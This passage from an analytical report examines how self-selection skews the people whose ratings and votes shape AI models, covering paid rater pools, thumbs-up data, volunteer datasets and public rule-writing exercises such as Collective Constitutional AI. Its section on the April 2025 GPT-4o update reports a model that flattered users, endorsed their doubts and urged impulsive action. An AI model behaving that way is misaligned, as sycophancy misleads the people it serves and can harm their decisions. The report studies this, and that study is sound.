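| Has a bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Has an income of $100,000 or more | 6% | 47% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
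| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |
| Believes that sentient AIs already exist | 11% | 17% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

The largest gaps were in income and experience with AI. Nearly half of the Ipsos respondents had done none of the listed AI-related activities, such as talking to an AI, discussing AI with a friend, or reading a book about its ethics, compared with only one in six on Prolific, which recruits and pays its members entirely online. The Prolific respondents were also more liberal and less religious on average. They expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

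The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even though the institute weighted the answers to match the census for this comparison. With samples of this size, a gap of about four percentage points is statistically significant, so the differences were common but not necessarily large. The nine-point gap on the ban is big enough to matter to a campaigner or a legislator, but a majority supported the ban in both samples. The institute excluded "No opinion" answers when it calculated support, so the 57% and 66% describe only people who gave an opinion and do not show how many people on either platform were indifferent.

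The Ipsos and Prolific samples are both self-selected, so the Ipsos results can't be assumed to represent the American public. Ipsos drew its respondents from opt-in panels, including its own and those of Dynata, Disqo and other companies. Census quotas fix how many women in their fifties from the Midwest a sample contains, but not which of them sign up to answer surveys. The study also has no data on people who refused to join either pool.

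This limits what we can learn from the gap. If people who dislike AI also tend to avoid online surveys of every kind, both samples would understate opposition to AI, and comparing them would not reveal it. True support for the ban could also be above 66% or below 57%. Panels can be well off on questions where the true figures are known. Eckman and colleagues show results from the Pew Research Center in which seven online samples missed a set of 20 benchmarks by an average of 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points.

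The Ipsos sample is still much closer to the US census on income and somewhat closer on education, although 47% of its members reported incomes of $100,000 or more, against 39% in the census. One of the researchers roughly estimated that Ipsos charges 40 to 50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long.

The evidence is also limited for AI developers because nobody in this study rated a chatbot's answers. Someone who worries about sentient AI may have the same taste in recipes or cover letters as someone who doesn't. The results are most relevant to questions about AI itself, such as whether a chatbot should claim to have feelings or how it should discuss its own risks.

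### How much the measured differences explain

One obvious explanation for the gap is that Prolific members know more about AI, and that people who know more about AI hold different views. The institute tested explanations of this kind with a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' average scores into two parts:

gap = explained part + unexplained part

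The explained part comes from differences in characteristics that the survey measured, such as age, income and exposure to AI. For each characteristic, the calculation is:

contribution = difference between the groups' averages × effect of the characteristic on the score

A regression estimates each characteristic's effect, which is how much the score tends to change when that characteristic rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The effect may differ between the two groups, and the institute's version weights both groups equally. The explained part is the sum of the contributions, and the rest is unexplained.

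On the index of moral concern for AI, Ipsos respondents averaged 2.94 and Prolific respondents 2.51. The measured characteristics explained 4.3% of this 0.43 gap, or about 0.02.

Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI than Ipsos respondents, even though they read and watched more about it. People with more of this exposure tended to show more concern, so exposure alone would have put the Prolific average about 0.04 above the Ipsos average. The decomposition records exposure as contributing −9.1% to the gap. The contribution is negative because exposure works in the opposite direction to the gap.

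This is also how the unexplained share can exceed 100%. On an index of how people should treat sentient AIs, the Ipsos average was 0.19 higher, but the measured characteristics predicted that it would be about 0.23 lower. The unexplained part is the difference between the two, 0.42, or 220% of the actual gap. The measured characteristics predicted a gap in the wrong direction on four of the six indices.

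The 220% figure means that the measured characteristics do not explain why the samples differed. It does not mean that they differed greatly, because the percentages are shares of gaps, and some of the gaps are small. The researchers concluded that it would be hard to make Prolific results match Ipsos results by adjusting for demographics or by recruiting only Prolific members with little exposure to AI.

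The method does not identify what makes up the unexplained part. Some of it may be self-selection that demographics do not capture. For example, 60-year-olds who join Prolific may think differently from similar 60-year-olds who join another panel. Some may come from characteristics that the survey measured badly. "Exposure to AI", for instance, does not distinguish a person who reads enthusiastic product reviews from one who reads about job losses. Some may have nothing to do with opinions. If members of one panel click through surveys more carelessly, their averages will differ from the other panel's even if both groups hold the same views.

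### Changing the raters within one pool

Whereas the Sentience Institute asked people about AI in general, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate actual answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, all through Prolific, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to chatbots. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". About 7% dropped out after the survey, leaving 1,396 who held at least one conversation.

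The researchers recruited about 300 participants in each of the UK and the US, in samples matched to the national census on age, ethnicity and gender. Both samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct this. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas so that the countries with the most Prolific members would not dominate. The dataset as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and only 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models.

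Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how often each one's replies beat the others', then recalculated the ranking for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. The order can change far more easily among 21 models, many with similar scores, than among the six in *Whose Gold?*.

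Some of that movement is probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants from the whole pool, the top ten models' scores varied too much to rank them clearly. The regions outside the UK and US had about 900 participants in total, so most regional groups cannot have been much larger than 100. A seven-place move in a group of that size might shrink or disappear with different raters from the same region.

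A second experiment tested how well a model chosen by one group suits everyone else. The researchers drew a small panel from the UK or US sample, chose the model that the panel rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample and various subgroups had rated that model. They repeated this many times with panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. They also drew panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

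Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the sample as a whole liked less. In the US, panels of 100 men also made choices that the whole sample liked less than the choices of mixed panels of 100. Compared with mixed panels, panels of 100 white people made choices that the whole sample liked slightly more on average but that people who were not white liked less, so a developer looking only at the overall average would have thought the all-white panels were an improvement.

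No panel of raters could have picked a model that everyone preferred. In the US sample, people chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Part of the apparent bias in a ranking may therefore come from choosing one model for a population with varied tastes.

The models in PRISM are long out of date, but the experiment on panels does not depend on which models are best. Its weakness for studying self-selection is that everyone in it had joined Prolific. The men-only panels show what happens when an organiser leaves out women who signed up, but not what happens when women never sign up. Kirk and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' incentives may not match those of wider populations.

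### Whether raters choose tasks by topic

Platform members also choose which tasks to accept. A rater who can judge either advice about divorce or holiday itineraries may pick the task she cares about, the one that pays better or the one listed first. If people seek out topics they have strong views on, a developer who pays raters could still hear mostly from a committed minority. If people avoid topics that upset them, the developer will hear too little from those whose experience of these topics has been most painful.

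There is little direct evidence on this. A paper in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) argues that workers often choose tasks fairly arbitrarily and may avoid some tasks or abandon them early for fear of losing out, which skews the group that remains. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often it happens or which topics it affects.

In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotion and bias, and fewer of them did the tasks that came later in the list. The researchers suggest tiredness or prioritising as the reason. Because every participant saw the tasks in the same order, nobody can tell whether people skipped a later task because of its subject or because they wanted to stop. The researchers recommend shuffling the order in future.

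PRISM offers the best indirect evidence because its participants chose what to talk about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. Only 11% of the links that Kirk and colleagues tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce about 1%, so topic choice does depend on who people are. People with opposite views also raised the same topics. Of the participants who asked whether God exists, for example, seven were religious and seven were not.

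However, these people had already accepted the job, and the instructions asked each of them to have two conversations about something controversial. Someone who hates arguing about politics could pick a milder topic, but could avoid controversy altogether only by ignoring the instructions or leaving. On an ordinary platform, that person would skip the listing without the developer ever knowing.

Job candidates faced a similar choice when OpenAI asked them which topics they felt comfortable judging. Because the company used the answers to select labelers, a candidate who admitted to finding a subject distressing may have been less likely to be hired. OpenAI did not publish how the rejected candidates answered.

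A platform could measure the effect of topic fairly cheaply by offering the same rating task to two random groups of members, telling only one group the topic in advance, and comparing how many in each group accept and which answers they prefer. It would also need to count members who quit after discovering the topic, since they would have declined the task if they had known the topic in advance.

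## Feedback from users and volunteers on deployed systems

Paid raters have to judge every answer in a task they accept. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes usually see thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but they almost always ignore them.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often 372 programmers at Google rated answers from an AI assistant in the company's code editor over nine weeks. The programmers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two people. These were the keener users, because the study excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests, roughly half of the people who used the assistant.

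### Who clicks, and when

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners. If the plan is fine, she goes shopping without rating it. A thumbs-up would take a second, but it wouldn't improve the plan she already has. If the chatbot puts peanuts in three meals after she mentioned a peanut allergy, she may be annoyed enough to click thumbs-down, or she may just type a correction or close the window.

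Developers get feedback from only some users, and on only some of the answers those users see. A person who thinks chatbots shouldn't give advice won't ask for any, so she never gets the chance to rate it. Someone who does ask sees the rating buttons but has no reason to click them after most answers. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe such ratings as missing not at random, because people click when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong.

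Users' choice of when to rate can distort the result even if they all have the same habits. Suppose users would be happy with 9,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. If they rate 0.3% of the good answers and 3% of the bad ones, the developer receives 27 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the answers were good.

Self-selection matters less when the developer only wants to compare two models. As long as people's clicking habits stay the same, the model with more good answers will tend to get the higher share of thumbs-up. But a friendlier model could change those habits, for instance by making pleased users more likely to click.

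The buttons also appear as soon as the answer does, before the user has acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted, regretted it, and came back to the conversation to say so. The paper notes that others may have felt the same regret without returning.

### Frequent users and people interested in AI

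In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who gives feedback. They advertised the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on Discord. To reach people outside these circles, they also recruited paid respondents through Prolific, after asking candidates whether they used chatbots and submitted feedback. Of the respondents, 63% were men, more than three quarters were under 35, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

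Cooper and Zafiroglu tested which characteristics were associated with having clicked a thumbs button, and which with having written a comment in the box that opened afterwards. They measured each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

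| Characteristic | Thumbs | Written comment |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person uses ChatGPT | 0.166* | 0.170 |
| How often the person follows AI topics | 0.124 | 0.170 |
| Earlier use of AI tools | 0.037 | 0.154* |
| Region | 0.038 | 0.192* |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Gender | 0.080 | 0.069 |

Frequent users were more likely to have clicked, but the relationship is weak. For a yes-or-no question like this one, the square of V is the share of the variation that a characteristic accounts for, and frequency of use accounts for less than 3%. Even this relationship may have little to do with willingness to give feedback. The survey recorded whether people had ever submitted such feedback, and daily ChatGPT users have had many more chances to do so than people who log in once a month.

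Frequent users will dominate the data anyway, because they see more answers to rate and prolific raters carry extra weight in a reward model.

The evidence on interest in AI is weaker still. People who often followed AI topics were somewhat more likely to have clicked, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest that the feedback features appeal more to people who use ChatGPT often or know about AI. Their results support the claim about knowledge of AI for written comments but hardly at all for thumbs ratings, where earlier use of AI tools made almost no difference.

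These respondents had volunteered too, for a survey about feedback. Of the 526, 76% said they had clicked a thumbs button, and just over half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The Google programmers rated an answer in only 2% of their conversations. The products differ, and people may overestimate how often they click, but a survey about feedback probably also attracts people who like giving it. The weak associations might therefore be stronger, or absent, among ChatGPT users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that their sample doesn't statistically represent any group.

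Seventy-eight survey respondents who had given no feedback explained why: 27 didn't know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and had felt no need. Only one was dissatisfied and believed that feedback would change nothing. That view is probably more common than one in 78, because people who think feedback is pointless are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

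Clicks and comments also capture some opinions better than others. Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common motive was wanting to contribute to AI development, and the least common on the survey's list was raising a social or ethical concern. Ruth could use a thumbs-down to say that advice was bad, but neither button lets her say that the chatbot should not have given any advice.

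### Volunteers who built a dataset

OpenAssistant, an early attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, relied on volunteers for about 95% of the messages in its dataset and generated the rest by machine. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people wrote messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the chatbot. They also ranked each other's messages and gave 461,292 quality ratings.

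To find out who these people were, the organisers announced a survey on the project's Discord channel. They received 270 answers, equal to 2% of the volunteers. Of those who answered, 89.1% were men, and their median age was 26. The respondents were therefore self-selected twice, first by joining the project and then by answering the survey. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the announcement favoured people who were active on Discord at the time, and that active contributors were probably more likely to respond. But they also give 89.1% as the share of men among "the annotators", not just among those who answered the survey.

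Most of the 13,500 volunteers may well have been young men, since the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community, but the survey can't establish the proportion. It may be more representative of the dataset than of the volunteers. A small number of people contributed a large part of the dataset, and if they were also the most likely to answer the survey, the 270 respondents may have written and rated far more than 2% of the data.

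The survey is much less useful for judging how volunteers felt about the project. More than 95% of respondents said they were glad to have contributed, but anyone who had left in annoyance was unlikely to be on the Discord channel to see the announcement.

The project's publicity and design also affected what it collected. Spanish was one of the two dominant languages, after well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community promoted the project. Volunteers could choose their type of task, and writing opening prompts was so popular that the organisers ran a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consisted of an opening prompt still waiting in that lottery.

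The website also awarded points and ranked contributors on leaderboards. A reply earned extra points if other volunteers ranked it highly, so a competitive volunteer had a reason to write what the existing community liked.

### An open platform in France

The French government's site for comparing language models has invited everyone to take part since October 2024. A visitor ticks a consent box, types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. There is no account to create and no payment. By February 2026 the site had recorded more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, according to *compar:IA*.

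The site's team promotes it through workshops, public talks and schools. Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026.

The site doesn't collect voters' age, occupation, education or place of residence, because the team wanted to protect privacy and make it easy to join. Without this information, the team can't weight the votes to match the French population or tell whether a model is popular with everyone or with one group. It does know that 89% of the prompts are in French and that about a third concern science, technology or education.

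The site identifies visitors only by short-term session numbers, so the 250,000 votes could have come from 200,000 people or from a few thousand enthusiasts who kept returning. For the same reason, the team can't give each person equal weight.

The team is considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. These would help, but as with OpenAssistant, the data would describe only the voters who chose to answer.

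The team admits that its voters select themselves and lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and says that recruiting through schools and institutions reinforces this. That may be true of adults who sign up for an AI workshop, but pupils whose teacher opens the site in class didn't choose to be there. Schools could be one of the few ways the site reaches people who don't care about chatbots, although they would also make the voters younger. Classroom use also undermines the team's argument that unpaid votes reflect "spontaneous public engagement", since a class exercise is assigned.

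Selection affects which questions people ask as well as who votes. The team suspects that many visitors come to test the models and so write shorter, simpler prompts than they would if they needed help. Because the team publishes the data, people are reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions. Before publication, it removes the roughly 5% of conversations that appear to contain personal information, along with their votes. This probably removes a larger share of conversations about users' own health, family or money. The team calls its ranking of models indicative, and the data probably cannot support a stronger claim.

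### Feedback in the next message

Developers can also infer feedback from users' next messages. If a user asks for a dinner plan and then replies "No, I said no peanuts", the reply shows that she is dissatisfied with the plan, even if she never submits a rating.

Nam and colleagues tried this on the Google programmers' conversations. A language model rated each message that followed an answer on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, which made this signal more than 13 times as common as thumbs ratings. The researchers checked 150 messages by hand and agreed with the model on 75% of them. They agreed with it more often on complaints (85%) than on praise (69%).

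At that rate, the average programmer in the study, who sent about 97 messages, would leave about eight readable reactions in nine weeks, compared with half a click on the feedback buttons. So the method probably reaches many people who never use the buttons. But it only works when the user sends a follow-up message, and a third of the conversations had only one message from the user. Those users may have received the right answer or given up.

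*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model directly on users' follow-up messages and has a similar limitation. If someone asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message provides almost no training signal about the first answer.

Inferring feedback from conversations also yields more data from people who send more messages. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 user messages, compared with about 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Frustrated people may need more attempts to get what they want, but longer conversations also offer more chances to detect a complaint. If each follow-up had a 7% chance of being negative, a conversation with three follow-ups would have a 20% chance of containing a complaint, and one with nine would have a 48% chance. A developer who trains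 on every detected complaint will therefore learn most from people who continue the conversation and object to the responses.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, under a much broader definition that included rephrased requests and requests for clarification. Most of these conversations came from an earlier set in which other researchers had already found feedback, so the figure overstates how common feedback is in ordinary use. Praise was rare, as it was at Google.

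Praise was scarce, and in both collections the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A developer who simply trained on praise would give these users extra influence.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' complaints could improve a model. They showed a stronger model each complaint, had it rewrite the criticised answer, and trained the first model on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks, and they concluded that users' follow-ups are a noisy signal.

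In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that user criticism helps models improve their answers, despite earlier disappointing results. They asked two models to improve 1,000 answers that users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of complaints that the larger model resolved from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. They attribute the earlier results to AI judges, which often failed to recognise the better answer. When only the version written with the feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

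This is good evidence that complaints contain useful information, though the exact percentages are uncertain. An AI judge also decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone else wanted the change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Adding that requirement for everyone would be a mistake, so they had a language model keep only the feedback that should apply to all future users asking the same question, which came to 47.9%.

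A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions in a sample, but nobody asked the other users. This matters less for a wrong date or a software bug, which is an error for everybody. But for tone, caution or whether to give advice at all, the developer would be replacing the preferences of users who gave no feedback with a model's guess about them.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

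OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest explanation of why the update was sycophantic. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem.

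Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. After the release, OpenAI needed a weekend of monitoring, which included user feedback, to conclude that something was wrong. User feedback therefore helped both to cause and to reveal the problem, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the later feedback came from the buttons or from complaints elsewhere.

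ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. OpenAI did not report in either statement how many users rated answers, how often they did so or how they differed from other users.

The data could have favoured flattery because almost everyone enjoys an agreeable answer when they first read it, in which case ratings from a perfectly representative group would have had the same fault. Or people who enjoy flattery could be more likely to rate answers, which would be participation bias. The trial before release might have helped separate these explanations, because OpenAI's trials also measure how people use a model, whether or not they rate anything. But the company did not publish separate results for each measure.

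*Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave favourable ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. This suggests the problem is not unique to ChatGPT. But these ratings also came only from users who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation, so they don't show how the same user would have rated a less agreeable reply.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with ratings that people give before they know how an answer turned out. The company also planned an optional test phase before some releases, for "users interested in giving us direct feedback". People who seldom use the feedback buttons probably wouldn't sign up.

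## Case reports from public exercises that write rules for AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI models should behave, and all three recruited participants instead of relying on volunteers to come forward. The people they invited could still refuse, and organisers seldom publish how many did.

### Who wrote the statements

In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic tried to find out what US adults want from a chatbot. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 of them to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues could not match the sample on race because they relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, and they did not match it on education.

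Participants voted on Polis, an open-source website. The team supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes in all. Anthropic gives the average as 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is 38 each. Somebody may have divided by the number of statements, 1,127, which does give 34, or the count may include votes from people whom the team later removed.

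The 1,127 statements work out at about one per person, but most participants probably wrote none. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations on many subjects and found that only 15.8% of participants wrote anything. If the same was true here, about 160 people wrote an average of seven statements each, and the other 840 only voted on those people's statements. Huang and colleagues report the totals but not how many participants wrote statements. Their participants may have been more or less willing to write than most, since they came through a survey company and had to vote 30 times first.

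The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that ran the exercise with Anthropic, moderated the statements, keeping 275 and removing the other 76%. In Gelauff's conversations, moderators rejected only about 45% of what participants wrote. Some of the statements the project removed were duplicates or nonsense, but others expressed opinions that didn't fit the format. The moderators removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. They also removed one to keep AI away from people with criminal records. A participant mainly concerned with who should be allowed to use AI, or whether companies should build it at all, could have completed the exercise without affecting the result.

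### How agreement between groups selected the rules

Polis sorts participants into groups of people who voted alike. In this exercise there were two groups, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group A who agreed × share of group B who agreed

The score runs from 0 to 1. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring statements until it also had 95, which put the cutoff at 0.723. To reach that cutoff, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups, or more in one to offset less in the other.

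Suppose group A has 800 members, 95% of whom agree with a statement, and group B has 200, 60% of whom agree. Overall, 88% of participants agree, but the score is 0.57 and the statement fails. The method is meant to let a minority block a rule this way.

However, a minority can block a rule only if its members take part. Suppose 90% of group A want the chatbot to give personal advice, but only 20% of group B, made up of people like Ruth, agree. The rule scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and fails. If nobody in group B had joined, Polis would have split group A in two, because it always reports at least two groups, as Gelauff explains. With 90% agreement in each new group, the rule would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. In a simple majority vote, Ruth's side would have lost whether it took part or not. A consensus-based method can therefore be more sensitive than a majority vote to who is missing.

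Pressing "Pass / Unsure" also lowers a statement's score, because it doesn't count as agreement. If indifferent people had joined and passed on everything, all the scores would have fallen, and much the same 95 ideas would have ranked highest. But if they had agreed with simple statements and passed on abstract ones, the ranking would have changed.

After selecting the statements, the team combined those that expressed the same idea. This stops a prolific author from gaining influence through repetition, but it also discards evidence that many people thought of the same idea independently. The team debated this choice and was not sure it was right. Anthropic published the resulting 75 rules in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They include nine of the 21 opening statements, either alone or merged with others. Huang and colleagues thought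 the opening statements were unlikely to have made a material difference, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them.

The votes showed little polarisation, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI development might therefore avoid party divisions. But Polis tends to produce agreement whatever the subject. In Gelauff's conversations, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. The software probably contributes to this by showing popular statements more often. Under the formula that Polis intended to use from 2018 to 2025, a statement that ten people have all agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that ten people have all rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. The first few voters therefore strongly influence how many others see a statement.

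Many of the 75 rules are also so general that people who stayed away would hardly have objected to them. One is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and another is to choose the response that is "as smart as possible". If participation bias affected the constitution, it more likely did so through the contested statements, where different voters could have changed the score.

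### What the screen selected for

Anthropic admitted only people who said they had recently both discussed generative AI and read news about it. The paper's main text describes the filter more loosely, as excluding people with "no familiarity" with generative AI, but Appendix A.2 confirms the stricter rule in the blog post by Huang and colleagues. Someone who used ChatGPT every day but had not discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month would have failed the screening.

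The questions also offered other topics, such as the economy, TikTok and the 2024 elections. The published wording doesn't make clear whether candidates could pick more than one topic. If they could pick only one, the screen admitted only people who chose AI over every other topic on both lists.

The team defended the screen by pointing out that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. That figure comes from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of 10,701 adults whom Pew had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Only 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, and 14% had used it. The 18% figure is probably a better guide than the 58% to how many people would have passed the screen. Awareness may have grown by the time Anthropic recruited its participants, but the screen could still have excluded most American adults.

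Anthropic's screen for people who followed AI news would have excluded people with less education or lower incomes more often. Among people with no more than a high school education, 41% had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 71% of those with a bachelor's degree and about 80% of those with a postgraduate degree. Awareness also rose with income. Anthropic's sample matched the population on income, so it should have included enough poorer people, but they too had to follow AI news to take part.

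Anthropic added the screen because participants in its pilots submitted off-topic statements, even after the team tried other ways of explaining the subject. The one example it quotes begins "The first time you have a chance at the top" and rambles without a point. It reads as if someone had tapped the suggested words on a phone keyboard until the box was full, which would suggest haste rather than ignorance about AI. The team calls such submissions "spammy" in the paper's appendix. An attention check might have caught the hasty participants and kept careful people who had never read about chatbots.

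The screen would be fine if the target population were Americans who follow AI, but the policy memo on Huang and colleagues' exercise describes "a roughly representative sample of 1,000 U.S. adults" and does not mention the screen. The Collective Intelligence Project's announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, also omits the screen and calls the participants a representative group of 1,000 Americans. The paper is more careful and says its authors tried to avoid strong claims about the will of the US public as a whole.

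The paper doesn't report how many people ignored the invitation or failed the screen. Those who failed had already opened the survey and answered two questions. If the team had let a few hundred of them vote on the 275 statements, it could have measured how much the screen changed the result.

### The Democratic Inputs grants

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more supportive of how AI models behave. We would expect this if people who are easier to recruit are also easier to please. It also fits the Sentience Institute's finding that Prolific members saw AI as less of a threat than Ipsos respondents did. The finding is a reason to expect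 bias in online samples, but it can't be used to correct that bias because OpenAI gives no numbers and doesn't name the teams or say whom the online recruits were more optimistic than.

Most of the teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. Those who did take part could still lose some of their influence afterwards. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, ran focus groups online and in person, but had trouble transcribing them because speech recognition software worked poorly in languages such as Tagalog and Hiligaynon.

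Many teams also reported that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concludes that organisers may need to repeat such exercises frequently. People may well have changed their minds about an unfamiliar subject, but the results could also have changed because different people took part on different days. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser would have to ask the same people twice.

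A committed minority does not always win. In every session of the Collective Dialogues project, a small group felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse to answer certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disliked. Strong feelings bring people to an open vote, but they don't give anyone extra votes once an organiser has recruited a broader group. The project team then looked for policies that different political groups could accept, and every guideline it produced with US participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

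vTaiwan's *Recursive Public* reports that the project reached more than 1,000 people through unfunded snowballing, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. It infers that a significant proportion of the general public wants to take part in governing AI. A thousand volunteers can't establish that, because snowballing leaves no list of who received an invitation, so the team couldn't calculate how many people ignored it. The project also found firm consensus, meaning at least 70% agreement, on 307 of 389 statements, but this may partly reflect the recruitment method, since people tend to recruit friends who agree with them.

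This bias matters only if companies act on the results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, lists biased participant selection among the problems the grants revealed, and concludes that AI companies have not meaningfully adopted such methods. OpenAI's next exercise is at least a partial exception, because the company changed some of its rules afterwards.

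### What 80% agreement with the Model Spec means

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that about 1,000 people in 19 countries had largely agreed with its Model Spec. The company said it wanted to reflect the values of "all the people we serve", but did not define its target population more precisely. About a third of the participants lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's people. All had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI mentions other entry criteria without listing them, and does not report how many people it invited or how many refused.

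The participants never read the Model Spec. OpenAI told a separate AI model to rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement.

OpenAI acknowledges that this model was trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. If the people who supplied that data resembled the participants, the 80% partly measures agreement between two groups of willing raters and may overstate how closely the participants agreed with the written rules. It also does not measure the views of people who were not asked.

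Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People in different countries are likely to disagree about these subjects, so the English requirement may matter more here than the overall figure suggests. A Kenyan or Japanese participant who reads English well enough to compare four long answers may view sexual content quite differently from a neighbour who doesn't.

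After an internal review that also considered safety and practicality, OpenAI adopted some of the changes it had drawn from the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check with participants that its proposals matched what they had meant. Because staff made the final choice, comparing the revised Spec with public opinion would measure their judgement as well as any participation bias.

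### Who came back for CoVal

During the same exercise, participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues turned these into CoVal, a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, which they released in January 2026.

On average, about 17 people rated each prompt. If OpenAI assigned people to prompts at random, about two in five prompts would have had no rater from a group that made up 5% of the participants.

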